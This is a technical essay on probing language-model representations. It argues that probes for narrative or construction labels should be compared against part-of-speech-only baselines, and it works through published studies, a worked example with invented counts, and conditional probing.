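The published figures are enough to put an upper limit on one very simple rule: label every pronoun and proper noun "character" and everything else "others". Pronouns and proper nouns make up 78.8% of the 1,177 "character" tokens, or about 927. If none of the "others" tokens were pronouns or names, the rule would also get all 3,570 of those right:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{927 + 3{,}570}{5{,}088} \approx 0.88$$

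The rule never predicts "time", "space" or "causality", so its recall on those three labels is zero:

$$\text{macro recall} \le \frac{0.788 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0}{5} \approx 0.36$$

These limits are calculated from the study's tables, and nobody has run the rule on the data. Its real accuracy would be lower, because it gets every pronoun or name among the "others" tokens wrong. The *it* in the novel's first sentence is probably one such token. If there were 200 of them, accuracy would be 84%. Place names labelled "space" would not lower accuracy further, since the rule gets every "space" token wrong anyway.

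The limits are also approximate because some annotated tokens contain several words, and it is unclear how the study counted their tags. This matters little for "character", where 95.8% of the tokens are single words, but more for "space" and "time", where about 30% contain several words.

| Classifier | What it sees | Accuracy | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | BERT vectors | 94% | 0.83 |
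| Simple tag rule | whether the token is a pronoun or name | at most about 88% | at most about 0.36 |
| Majority baseline | nothing | 70.1% | 0.20 |
| Control probe | random vectors | 47% | about 0.20 expected |

The rule could close up to three quarters of the accuracy gap between the majority baseline and the probe. The rest is informative, particularly for "character". If the test set has the same mix of tags as the whole dataset, about 75 of its 353 "character" tokens are neither pronouns nor names. The probe missed only about 11 "character" tokens, so it must have found more than 60 of these 75. It wrongly applied the label only about seven times.

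A classifier that saw only each token's own tag could hardly match this, because to find the characters among the common nouns, it would have to label every common noun "character", including *truth* and *fortune*. So the probe almost certainly uses something beyond the token's own part of speech. It could be using information about characters or word identity, since the same nouns for people can occur in both training and test.

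For the rare labels, the comparison is much less clear. Other classifiers that use tags could exceed the simple rule's macro recall of 0.36. For example, a cruder rule could label every subordinating conjunction, adverb and adposition "causality", every pronoun and name "character", and the rest "others". It would find all 25 "causality" tokens, whereas the probe found three quarters of those in its test set. If half of the "others" tokens fell into the remaining word classes, the cruder rule's macro recall would be about 0.46.

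This rule would be useless in practice because it would label hundreds of ordinary prepositions and adverbs as causal. But it shows that a classifier can raise its macro recall by overusing a rare label, so any comparison should also include precision. A trained part-of-speech-only classifier with the same class weights as the probe would assign labels more sensibly and might do even better. Until someone trains one, we can't tell how much of the probe's 0.83 comes from word class.

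### Constructions found by searching for tags

Construction grammar is a family of linguistic theories in which sentence patterns carry meaning of their own. In *She painted the wall red*, for example, the pattern conveys that painting changed the wall. Argument structure constructions are patterns that link a verb to its subject and objects. Liu and Wu tested whether BERT distinguishes four of them, using 800 fiction sentences, 200 per construction, from a British and an American corpus.

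They searched the corpora for sentences that matched patterns of tags, which the table gives in simplified form. They then checked each sentence by hand and discarded those that did not fit the definition of the construction.

| Construction | Example | Search pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Resultative | *She painted the wall red* | verb, noun or pronoun, adjective |
| Caused-motion | *He pushed the cart into the garage* | verb, noun, adverb or preposition |
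| Ditransitive | *She gave him a book* | verb, noun or pronoun, noun |
| Way | *He fought his way to the top* | verb, possessive, the word *way* |

Liu and Wu trained a separate linear classifier for each layer and each kind of token, and tested each classifier by cross-validation, with every sentence serving as test data once. In layer 1, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, which was the study's only baseline. From layer 2 on, accuracy was above 90% for every kind of token, including subjects, verbs, objects and determiners. It often exceeded 95% for verbs and for the special token that BERT places at the start of its input.

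The result for determiners looks the most impressive. A word such as *the* occurs in all kinds of sentences, so its vector can reveal the construction only if attention has brought in information from other words. Liu and Wu conclude that information about the construction spreads through the whole sentence.

But attention could spread information about word classes in the same way. If a determiner's vector recorded the sequence "verb, noun, adjective" nearby, that would be enough to identify most resultatives in this dataset, because the researchers used that sequence to collect the examples. It would not work perfectly, since natural sentences also contain other verbs, adjectives and prepositions.

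This case also shows that a part-of-speech-only baseline can be too weak. All determiners have the tag DET, so a classifier given only the tag of the probed token would score about 25%, and the probe would seem to detect much more than part of speech. A fair baseline would also need the tags of the surrounding words, because BERT's vectors can contain that information.

Sentences with the Way construction formed the tightest and most isolated cluster in BERT's vectors, and Liu and Wu take this as support for the construction's special status in linguistic theory. A simpler explanation is shared vocabulary, which alone would bring the sentences together, since all 200 contain a possessive followed by the word *way*.

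The reported layer 1 accuracy, near 25%, is hard to explain if the object in every Way sentence is *way*. A probe on object vectors should recognise those sentences from word identity, which BERT's vectors contain from the start, and could reach about 50% overall by guessing among the other three constructions. This discrepancy suggests that the layer-by-layer results need checking before anyone relies on them.

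Constructions and tags are partly linked by definition, because a construction pairs a form with a meaning and tags describe some of the form. The meaning can still vary while the tags stay the same. *She found the wall red* has the same tags as *She painted the wall red*, but finding the wall did not change its colour. A search for resultatives would return both sentences, and a careful annotator would discard the first. The discarded sentences would have made a good test, because a probe that relied on tags would accept them as resultatives.

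### Templates and look-alikes

The link was even tighter in an earlier study of almost the same question. Ramezani, Schilling and Krauss (2025), in *Analysis of argument structure constructions in the large language model BERT*, had GPT-4 write 2,000 sentences, 500 for each of four constructions. The set included plain transitive sentences such as *The baker baked a cake* in place of the Way construction. Each construction had its own template, and the study's count of word types works out as follows:

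| Construction | Determiners per verb | Prepositions per verb |
|---|---|---|
| Caused-motion | 3 | 1 |
| Resultative | 2 | 1 |
| Transitive | 2 | 0 |
| Ditransitive | 1 | 0 |

No two rows are the same, so a program that counted determiners and prepositions could identify the construction of every sentence that followed its template. The probes of Ramezani and colleagues also passed 90% from layer 2 on, but a high score on this dataset is weak evidence for anything beyond word classes. Ramezani and colleagues do not list a tag-only classifier among their methods. Liu and Wu switched to natural sentences, which made the shortcut less exact but did not remove it.

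Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, built their data so that the most obvious tag pattern did not help the probe. They studied expressions such as *day to day* and *chest to chest*, in which the same noun appears on both sides of *to*, and collected 456 look-alikes for comparison, such as *sticking plastic to plastic*, where the nouns match by coincidence. Most examples in both groups have the tags noun, preposition, noun. They also made sure that no noun occurred in both training and test, so the probe could not succeed by remembering that *day to day* is an instance of the construction.

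A linear probe on BERT's vector for *to* was more than 90% accurate by layer 5, while a classifier that saw only a static vector for the noun reached about 68%. The second classifier was a useful baseline because the construction favours certain kinds of noun, including body parts and units of time. The nouns' static vectors alone cannot explain the difference between the two scores, and the three words' own part-of-speech tags would rarely help a classifier.

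The tags of surrounding words might still help the probe, though. Look-alikes often follow a verb that takes the first noun as its object, and Scivetti and Schneider acknowledge that the two groups generally differ in syntactic structure. They did not run a tag-only baseline on the surrounding words. The test set also has 1,409 true instances and only 72 look-alikes, so overall accuracy depends very little on how often the probe misclassifies look-alikes.

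### "Semantic" labels in a diffusion language model

A diffusion language model fills in hidden tokens in a text over a series of steps. Lu studied when different kinds of information about a hidden word become available during this process. Lu gave LLaDA-8B-Base short Wikipedia passages with 40% of the tokens hidden, and the model filled them in over 32 steps. At each step, Lu saved the final-layer vectors at the hidden positions. Linear probes then predicted the word's part of speech, its coarse semantic category and the word itself.

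Accuracy for part of speech and semantic category changed in nearly the same way, rising from 57.9% to 60.2% and from 59.8% to 62.3% respectively. Accuracy for the exact word was much lower, rising from 13.4% to 15.5%. The part-of-speech scores are far below the 97% that Kuznetsov's probes reached on BERT, but BERT had the word in its input, whereas LLaDA had to infer it from context.

The similarity remained when Lu changed the dataset, the number of steps or the share of hidden tokens. The table gives the accuracies at the final step.

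| Setting | Part of speech | Semantic category | Exact word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 60.2% | 62.3% | 15.5% |
| Different Wikipedia dataset | 57.2% | 61.2% | 18.4% |
| 16 steps | 63.9% | 66.0% | 15.1% |
| 30% of tokens hidden | 59.6% | 62.2% | 12.5% |

The way Lu assigned the labels probably explains why the two scores stay so close. Lu took the part-of-speech labels from an automatic tagger and merged them into coarse groups. For the semantic labels, Lu used an automatic named-entity recogniser and rules to sort words into entities, numbers, content words, function words, punctuation and a remainder. Numbers, function words and punctuation are also groups in the part-of-speech scheme. Part of speech seems to mostly determine every semantic category except "entity", and even there, whether a word is a proper noun is a good predictor.

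If a word's semantic category followed entirely from its part-of-speech group, a probe that identified the group 60.2% of the time could score at least 60.2% on the categories. It would probably score slightly higher, since some tagging errors don't change the category. In all four settings, the semantic score is 2 to 4 points higher than the part-of-speech score, so one would expect these results even if the vectors contained no semantic information beyond word class.

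Lu cautiously describes the labels as a rough stand-in for semantic categories. The study's main finding, that coarse categories are easier to recover than exact words, also doesn't require the two sets of labels to be independent. But the two sets are not separate pieces of evidence.

It is also hard to judge how good 62.3% is, because Lu reports a majority baseline for the exact-word task (3.76%) but not for the other two. With only six semantic categories, one of which covers most content words, always guessing the most common category could score quite well. Testing how well the probe separates entities from other nouns would be more informative, since both share the same broad part-of-speech tag.

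## Building a part-of-speech-only baseline

A part-of-speech-only baseline is easy to build, since it needs only a tagged text, the probe's labels and a small classifier. But every step involves a choice, and careless choices usually weaken the baseline, which makes the probe look better than it is.

### Partial-input baselines

The idea comes from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Answering should require the premise, and in 2018 two research groups tested this by training classifiers on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs, always guessing the most common answer gives 34% accuracy. The hypothesis-only classifiers reached 67% in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta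 and colleagues, 2018) and 69% in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018).

This was possible because of how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three answers. For contradictions, they often used a negation such as *nobody* or *never*. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as *dog* with *animal*. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged this, since the example shown to the workers did the same. They called these patterns annotation artifacts. A codebook that ties prepositions to "space" has a similar effect, though by rule rather than habit.

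Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets. It beat the majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer, on six of them. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which had access to both sentences, scored 80.6%.

A classifier that gets only part of the input is now called a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes building one by choosing a part of the input, reducing every training and test example to that part, training a model from scratch, and testing it on the reduced test set. A part-of-speech-only baseline follows the same steps, except that the researcher replaces each word with its tag instead of cutting out a sentence.

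A high score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model trained on the full input uses it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. Some high scores are also harmless. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives models the answer options without the question. It doesn't count it as a shortcut if a model picks the right option by inferring the question. Similarly, a high score from part of speech alone is harmless when word class is part of the concept itself.

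### Why a low score does not clear the data

Feng and colleagues objected to the opposite inference. Researchers had been treating the failure of a partial-input baseline as evidence that a dataset was sound. To show why this doesn't follow, they hid the answer to each SNLI example in two code words, one added to the premise and the other to the hypothesis:

| Answer | Pairs of code words |
|---|---|
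| Entailment | A+B, C+D, E+F |
| Contradiction | A+F, C+B, E+D |
| Neutral | A+D, C+F, E+B |

Each code word occurs once with every answer, so it doesn't predict the answer on its own. In the extreme version of the dataset, where the code words are the only input, a classifier that sees one sentence can do no better than chance, but one that sees both can get every answer right by learning the nine pairs of code words, without learning anything about inference.

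Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real data. A hypothesis-only classifier built on BERT was right 70.1% of the time. When they added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the classifier now solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. Given the noun *camera*, for instance, it correctly judged that the premise contradicted "The young boy is crying". No person could infer that from *camera* alone, but in the training data, children who look at cameras are usually smiling.

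A partial-input score is a lower bound on how much a shortcut can achieve, a point Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*. If a tag-only classifier does badly, the researcher has ruled out only one form of one explanation, because the labels could still follow word identity, position in the sentence or a combination of tags that the classifier never received.

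### Choosing a tagset

A small tagset makes the result easy to interpret. If the 17 Universal Dependencies tags predict a label well, broad grammatical class is enough to predict it. A larger tagset makes a stronger baseline because it captures more of the finer distinctions, such as tense and number, that a model's vectors also contain. For a label about time, the Penn Treebank's 45 tags are a fairer test than the 17, since they separate past-tense from present-tense verbs.

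A larger tagset can miss distinctions that a smaller one makes. The Penn Treebank gives *to* the same tag in *to London* and *to leave*. *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset* maps the Penn tags onto twelve broad ones, so every *to* becomes a particle, even when it is a preposition. A baseline for "space" labels would then lose one of the most useful prepositions. *CGELBank* (2022), an English treebank based on the *Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, uses 11 tags for words that have 37 different Penn tags, and the two sets do not correspond exactly either.

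Running the baseline twice therefore makes sense, with the 17 tags as the main result and a finer tagset as a check. If only the finer tags predict the label, the researcher should find out which ones are responsible. Where the two tagsets correspond, tagging with the fine set and merging afterwards also helps. In the original experiments with the twelve-tag set, an English tagger trained on the Penn tags was 97.7% accurate after merging, compared with 96.8% for one trained directly on the twelve.

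### Gold or automatic tags

The baseline is likely to perform best with gold tags, which people have assigned or checked. Most probing datasets don't have them, so researchers usually rely on an automatic tagger. Even if the tagger is 97% accurate, its errors tend to fall on the words where the tag matters most.

Gold tags help neural parsers a great deal, while automatic tags barely help or even do harm. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2021) set out to explain this difference in *What Taggers Fail to Learn, Parsers Need the Most*. *On the Frailty of Universal POS Tags for Neural UD Parsers* (2020) found that parsers with automatic tags almost never did better than parsers with no tags. In one comparison in *An Investigation of the Interactions Between Pre-Trained Word Embeddings, Character Models* (2018), gold tags improved the parser's score by 3.5 points, while one tagger's automatic tags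 did not change it.

Shimoji (2026), in *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation*, traced the gap between automatic and gold part-of-speech tags to the tagger's errors. The study used about an hour of recorded speech in Irabu, an endangered Ryukyuan language of southern Japan, and trained a small model to label the grammatical function of each morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word). Without tags, the model was 89.3% accurate. Gold tags raised this to 93.7%, but automatic tags only to 89.7%. Where the tagger was right, automatic tags worked as well as gold ones. On the 34 test items the tagger got wrong, the model was 21.8% accurate with the wrong tag and 49.4% with no tag.

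Shimoji's model used morphemes as well as tags, so it was not a part-of-speech-only baseline. A part-of-speech-only baseline has no other input to compensate for a wrong tag, so tagging errors will usually make word class look less predictive than it is. If a probe beats the baseline, some of the difference may be due to these errors.

Part of the performance loss in Shimoji's experiment arose because the model was trained only on gold tags but tested on tags that could be wrong. A baseline should have the same kind of tags in training and testing. If the researcher has trained the tagger on the baseline's training text, its tags there will be unrealistically good. The usual remedy is jackknifing, in which the researcher divides the training text into parts and tags each part with a tagger trained on the others. This isn't necessary with an off-the-shelf tagger that has never been trained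 on the text.

Another useful check is to correct the tags in a random sample of test sentences by hand and measure how much the baseline's score changes. The sample must be random because correcting only the tokens with rare labels, for example, would make tag quality depend on the label.

### One tag or a window

The simplest baseline gets only the tag of the labelled word. The determiners in Liu and Wu's sentences showed that this can be too weak, because a BERT vector also reflects the surrounding words. A probe could therefore exploit a pattern such as "a noun after a preposition" without using any information about places. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) presents a set of probing tasks designed to measure how much such vectors reflect the surrounding words.

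A stronger baseline uses a window of tags, for example the word's own tag and the two on each side. It tests whether the parts of speech of the word and its neighbors can explain a probe's score. If the probe beats a baseline that uses only the word's own tag but not the window baseline, its extra success may come from local syntax. If it beats both, these tags are not enough to explain its score, at least with the classifier and tagset used.

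In the Irabu data, the word *ga* occurs 112 times with six different functions. When it is a case particle between two nouns, it usually marks possession (27 of 35 times), as in *father's boat*. When a verb follows, it marks the subject all 11 times. A baseline with only the tag of *ga* would have to give both uses the same label, but one that also had the next tag could separate most of them.

The window should match the context the model could use, so the baseline for a GPT-type model should exclude tags to the right of the word. Even then, the baseline has a slight advantage, because the tagger may have used later words to choose the tags.

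Very wide windows are unsuitable for this baseline because a sequence of twenty tags is nearly unique to its sentence, so a flexible classifier could use it to memorise sentences. The researcher can try several widths on validation data (data set aside for making such choices) and choose the width where the score levels off.

### Choosing a classifier

With a single tag as input, a lookup table that gives each tag its most frequent label is enough. Poliak and colleagues used the same kind of count to find words that reveal the answer. With a tag $t$ in place of their word, the share of label $y$ is

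$$p(y \mid t) = \frac{\text{count}(t, y)}{\text{count}(t)}$$

Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, makes the same predictions when its only input is one tag, because it can learn a separate score for every combination of tag and label. Its predictions can differ slightly for rare tags, since most software pulls the weights towards zero by default.

Logistic regression handles a window of tags better than a lookup table does. Three positions with 17 possible tags each allow 4,913 sequences, more than the 3,561 training tokens in the *Pride and Prejudice* study, so most sequences would appear rarely or never in the table's training data. Logistic regression needs only 51 inputs for the same window, because it learns a separate contribution for each tag in each position and adds them up.

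Logistic regression adds up the contribution of each input separately, so it can miss patterns that depend on combinations. For example, it would do no better than chance on the nine code-word pairs of Feng and colleagues, even with both words, because each word on its own is equally common with every answer. A decision tree or a small neural network could learn the pairs. If a label might depend on combinations of tags, the baseline needs a classifier of that kind. The baseline classifier should never be weaker than the probe, so if the probe has a hidden layer, the baseline should have one too.

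The input may matter more than the classifier. Three hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI, from one that counts words and word pairs to a fine-tuned BERT, scored 67%, 69% and 70%. Adding a single noun to the input helped more than replacing the simplest classifier with the strongest.

### Annotated units of several words

Some codebooks treat a phrase such as *into the neighbourhood* as one unit with one label, but a tagger gives it three tags. One solution is to use the tag of the phrase's head. The head is the noun *neighbourhood* in Universal Dependencies but the preposition *into* in the surface-syntactic variant.

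Another solution is to give the whole phrase its own tag. The tagging guide by UCREL, the Lancaster University research centre behind the CLAWS tagsets, does this only for a fixed list of expressions, such as *of course*, tagged as an adverb, and *according to*, tagged as a preposition.

It is usually best to treat the tags the way the study treats the vectors. If the probe gets the average of the word vectors, as in the study by Bei and colleagues, the baseline can get the average of the tags. For "in the kitchen", that would be one third preposition, one third determiner and one third noun. This also lets the baseline use the length of the phrase, since only a phrase can have fractional values. If annotators mark places as phrases and most other things as single words, length predicts the label, and a probe on averaged vectors may be able to detect length too. A separate baseline with only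 the number of words would show how well length alone predicts the label.

### Splits, weights and scores

The baseline needs the same training and test tokens as the probe, the same class weights and the same scores. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses identical splits for its probes and controls. It reports balanced accuracy (another name for macro recall) in some places as an average over the test portions and in others as one figure for all predictions together, and the two can easily differ. If a classifier finds the only "space" token in one portion and one of nine in another, its recall for that class is 0.56 averaged over the two portions but 0.20 over all ten tokens.

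A split can favour the probe even when the baseline uses the same one. A random split of tokens, like the one in the *Pride and Prejudice* study, lets the probe benefit from words it saw in training, but the baseline receives only one of 17 tags for each token and so has almost nothing to memorise. The split therefore inflates the probe's score much more than the baseline's, and the difference looks like evidence for the concept.

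Several recent studies have dealt with overlap between training and test sets. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probed for WordNet categories with a split that could put *dog* in the training set and *Dog* in the test set, so it repeated the analysis with all forms of a word in the same set. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) probed pairs of words and discarded every pair that had one word in each set. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used questions about scientists and kept all questions about the same person in the same set.

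The size of the effect varies. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) trained probes to recover the hidden state of artificial random processes, and compared a random split with two stricter ones, which used separate blocks of text or separate sequences. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median share of variation that the best probes explained was 0.986 with the random split, 0.970 with separate blocks and 0.976 with separate sequences. But for Qwen3.5-9B on one slowly changing process, the shares were 0.88, 0.64 and 0.74.

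For nouns and verbs, the researcher can split the data by word type, so that no test word occurs in training. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) also separates seen from unseen words, and compares accuracy on the two to measure memorization. Splitting by word type works poorly for pronouns and prepositions, because there are so few that holding out *for* or *she* can remove a large part of a label's examples. Splitting by document is more practical for these words. The probe can still recognise *she*, but training and test data don't share sentences or storylines from the same document.

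### Repeated runs and intervals

A single run can be misleading even when the experiment is otherwise correct. An early draft of Shimoji's paper reported that a more detailed version of one component lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds showed that the difference was noise.

The random seed has little effect on a part-of-speech-only baseline, because a lookup table has no random element and logistic regression reaches nearly the same solution every time. The data split matters much more. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, cites evidence that conclusions from one standard split can reverse on another, so it also used cross-validation. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) reported results on both a fixed split of its 28 phrases and repeated random splits, each with 21 phrases for training and seven for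 testing.

The researcher can use a bootstrap to put an interval around the difference between probe and baseline. They draw a new test set from the old one many times, with replacement, and record the difference each time. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) draws whole questions instead of single answers, because answers to one question are not independent, and uses the same draws for both sides of a comparison. In a token-labelling study, the researcher would draw whole sentences or, better, whole documents.

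### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A codebook has three labels, "character", "space" and "other", and a text of 1,000 tokens has four tags:

| Tag | character | space | other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRON | 180 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| NOUN | 60 | 40 | 300 | 400 |
| ADP | 0 | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| VERB | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 240 | 100 | 660 | 1,000 |

For simplicity, we assume that the training and test sets have exactly these proportions. Always guessing "other" gives an accuracy of 66% and a macro recall of 0.33.

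An unweighted lookup table predicts "character" for pronouns and "other" for everything else. It gets 180 + 300 + 90 + 250 = 820 tokens right, an accuracy of 82%. Its recall is 180/240 = 0.75 for "character", 0 for "space" and 640/660 = 0.97 for "other", so its macro recall is 0.57.

With balanced class weights, a "character" token counts $1{,}000 / (3 \times 240) = 1.39$ times, a "space" token 3.33 times and an "other" token 0.51 times. Multiplying the counts by these weights changes one prediction:

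| Tag | character | space | other | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRON | 250 | 0 | 10 | character |
| NOUN | 83 | 133 | 152 | other |
| ADP | 0 | 200 | 45 | space |
| VERB | 0 | 0 | 126 | other |

The table now labels prepositions "space". It labels 60 more "space" tokens correctly but 90 more "other" tokens incorrectly, so the number of correct tokens falls to 790 and accuracy to 79%. Recall is 0.75 for "character", 0.60 for "space" and 550/660 = 0.83 for "other", which gives a macro recall of 0.73.

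The prediction for nouns has a narrow margin. If the annotators had labelled ten of the 300 "other" nouns "space", the weighted table would assign all 400 nouns to "space". Accuracy would drop to 54%, but macro recall would barely change, at 0.71. An unlucky split could easily cause a shift of this size, which is a good reason to repeat the analysis and report both scores.

Accuracy and recall depend on which label comes out on top for each tag. Entropy uses the whole distribution. It measures the uncertainty about a label in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

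$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

In the example, the three labels contribute 0.494 bits (0.24 of the tokens), 0.332 bits (0.10) and 0.396 bits (0.66), for a total of 1.22. The next step is to calculate the entropy within each tag and average the results, weighted by how common the tag is:

| Tag | Share of tokens | Entropy of the label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRON | 0.20 | 0.469 | 0.094 |
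| NOUN | 0.40 | 1.054 | 0.422 |
| ADP | 0.15 | 0.971 | 0.146 |
| VERB | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.66 |

Once the tag is known, 0.66 bits of uncertainty remain. The difference is the mutual information between tag and label:

$$I(Y;T) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T) = 1.22 - 0.66 = 0.56 \text{ bits}$$

The tag therefore carries 0.56/1.22, or about 46%, of the information in the label. Nearly two thirds of the remaining uncertainty comes from the nouns, so nouns offer the most room to show that a probe detects more than word class.

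Gururangan and colleagues used a related measure, pointwise mutual information, to find the words most typical of each answer. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Prepositions labeled "space" make up 6% of the tokens, four times the 1.5% expected by chance (0.15 × 0.10), which gives a value of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. For pronouns and "character" it is 1.9 bits. The link between prepositions and "space" is thus slightly stronger than that between pronouns and "character", even though the unweighted table never predicts "space".

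A window can add to this. Suppose that 100 of the nouns directly follow a preposition, and that 5 of these are "character", 35 "space" and 60 "other". Suppose also that the previous tag reveals nothing more about the other word classes. The weighted table now predicts "space" for nouns after prepositions:

| Baseline | Accuracy | Macro recall | Label information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 66% | 0.33 | 0% |
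| Own tag, unweighted | 82% | 0.57 | 46% |
| Own tag, balanced weights | 79% | 0.73 | 46% |
| Own and previous tag, unweighted | 82% | 0.57 | 51% |
| Own and previous tag, balanced weights | 76.5% | 0.81 | 51% |

Without weights, adding the previous tag changes no predictions, and only the entropy shows that it contains extra information. With weights, adding it raises macro recall by 8 points. A simple grammatical pattern therefore does as well as a probe with a macro recall of 0.80, even though that probe would look clearly better than the single tag.

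Entropies computed from raw counts are too low when there are many tag sequences and few tokens, because a sequence that occurs only once seems to determine its label completely. It is safer to train the classifier on one part of the data and average $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct label on another part. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method of that name, which uses the same kind of estimate to measure what a model's vectors add to a baseline.

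### Common mistakes and their symptoms

The easiest mistake to make is comparing a weighted probe with an unweighted baseline. In the example, a weighted probe with a macro recall of 0.75 would seem to beat the part-of-speech baseline by 18 points, but its margin over a weighted baseline is only 2 points. When this mistake occurs, the baseline typically has zero recall on the rare labels and an accuracy close to or above the probe's.

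The opposite problem is a tagset that already contains the label. UCREL's CLAWS7 tagset has separate tags for locative nouns such as *Street*, temporal nouns such as *week*, locative adverbs, adverbs of time, and the preposition *for*. In Universal Dependencies, some treebanks add an optional feature, *AdvType*, which sorts adverbs into types that include location, time and cause. A baseline that used these tags would get the labels "space", "time" and "causality" partly from existing annotation.

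Nataraj and colleagues found an extreme version of this in medical imaging. Some models that outline lesions take a short caption along with the image, and in several datasets a program had computed the caption's size word (*small*, *medium* or *large*) from the correct outline. On six of seven test sets, the captions alone explained 54% to 77% of the variation in lesion size. In a part-of-speech baseline, the same problem appears as a sharp rise in the score from the coarse tagset to the fine one, with most of the gain coming from a few tags whose names resemble the labels. Merging those tags into their parent classes and rerunning the baseline shows how much they contributed.

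Tuning the tagger on the test text also makes the baseline too strong. This can happen when a researcher corrects the tagger's errors in the test chapters and retrains it on the corrections, or tries several taggers and keeps the one with the best test score. It can also happen by accident if the probing dataset comes from a public treebank that the tagger was trained on. A tagger that is more accurate on the test text than on similar text from elsewhere may have been tuned or trained on the test text. If the baseline does much worse in testing than in training, the researcher probably used gold tags for one and automatic tags for the other.

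Tags can also become misaligned with the labels when the tagger and the annotators split words such as *don't* differently. The baseline's score then falls towards the majority score, and the table of tags and labels contains many impossible combinations, such as punctuation marks labelled "character".

A last mistake is to respond to a high baseline score by deleting every token that the baseline gets right and testing the probe on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues warn against a similar shortcut for training data, because removing all contradictions that contain *no* would make the word a sign of the other two answers. Likewise, in the worked example, removing the 820 tokens that the unweighted table gets right leaves 180, in which every pronoun is "other" and every preposition is "space". A new lookup table would get 140 of them right, or 78%, compared with 56% for always guessing the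 most common label.

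## Measuring what the model adds beyond part of speech

With a probe score and a part-of-speech-only score on the same test tokens, the obvious next step is to subtract one from the other. For a representation $\phi(X)$ and a baseline $B$, Hewitt and colleagues write the difference as

$$\text{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

where Perf is whatever score the study uses. They call this baselined probing. If the baseline is well built, a clearly positive difference means that the vectors contain something the tags lack. A difference of zero is much harder to interpret, because vectors and tags may each supply a different part of the answer.

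### How subtraction fails

The baseline's worked example, an invented text of 1,000 tokens, can show this. A lookup table on tags was 82% accurate there. A representation could mark the 60 nouns labelled "character" and the 40 nouns labelled "space", and leave every other token blank. A probe on it would label those 100 nouns correctly and call everything else "other", which is right for another 660 tokens. Its accuracy would be 76%, so subtracting the baseline's accuracy would give −6 points and suggest that the representation adds nothing.

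A classifier with both the tag and the representation does far better than either alone. It gets 180 pronouns, all 400 nouns, 90 prepositions and 250 verbs right:

| Input | Accuracy | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 82% | 0.56 bits |
| Representation | 76% | 0.27 bits |
| Both | 92% | 0.98 bits |

The representation adds 0.42 bits to the information the tag provides, more than the 0.27 bits it provides alone. This is because a blank is more informative when the tag is known. If the word is a noun, a blank shows that it is "other".

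Real vectors are less extreme. BERT's vectors retain almost all part-of-speech information, so subtraction should usually come close to the right answer when the baseline uses single coarse tags. It is more likely to be wrong when the baseline includes information that a layer may have lost, such as exact word identity or the tags of neighbouring words.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues' solution is to give the baseline to both probes. The first probe receives $[B; \mathbf{0}]$, the baseline followed by a row of zeros. The second receives $[B; \phi(X)]$, the baseline followed by the vector. The result is the difference between their scores:

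$$\text{Perf}([B; \phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}])$$

The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length. Any constant would work, as would training the first probe on $B$ alone. Because both probes receive $B$, the vectors' measured contribution doesn't rise if they repeat information in the baseline or fall if they lack some of it.

Ordinary information theory is a poor basis for this comparison because it assumes a decoder with unlimited computing power. By its measure, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that, by the same measure, no layer of BERT can contain more information about a label than the sentence itself does.

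Hewitt and colleagues therefore use a theory of usable information, which Xu and colleagues had proposed in 2020. It restricts the decoder to a chosen family of functions $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about label $Y$ after seeing an input $R$ is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[r](y)\big]$$

Here $f[r](y)$ is the probability that probe $f$ gives to the correct label, and the infimum picks the best probe in the family. The information that the vectors add to the baseline is the drop in this uncertainty:

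$$\text{information added} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid [B; \mathbf{0}]) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid [B; \phi(X)])$$

In practice, researchers train the probes instead of finding the best possible ones, and use the average loss on held-out data to estimate the expected loss. In theory the result cannot be negative, since a probe can give the vector zero weight. An estimate can still fall slightly below zero if the second probe overfits its extra inputs.

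### What conditioning on word identity revealed

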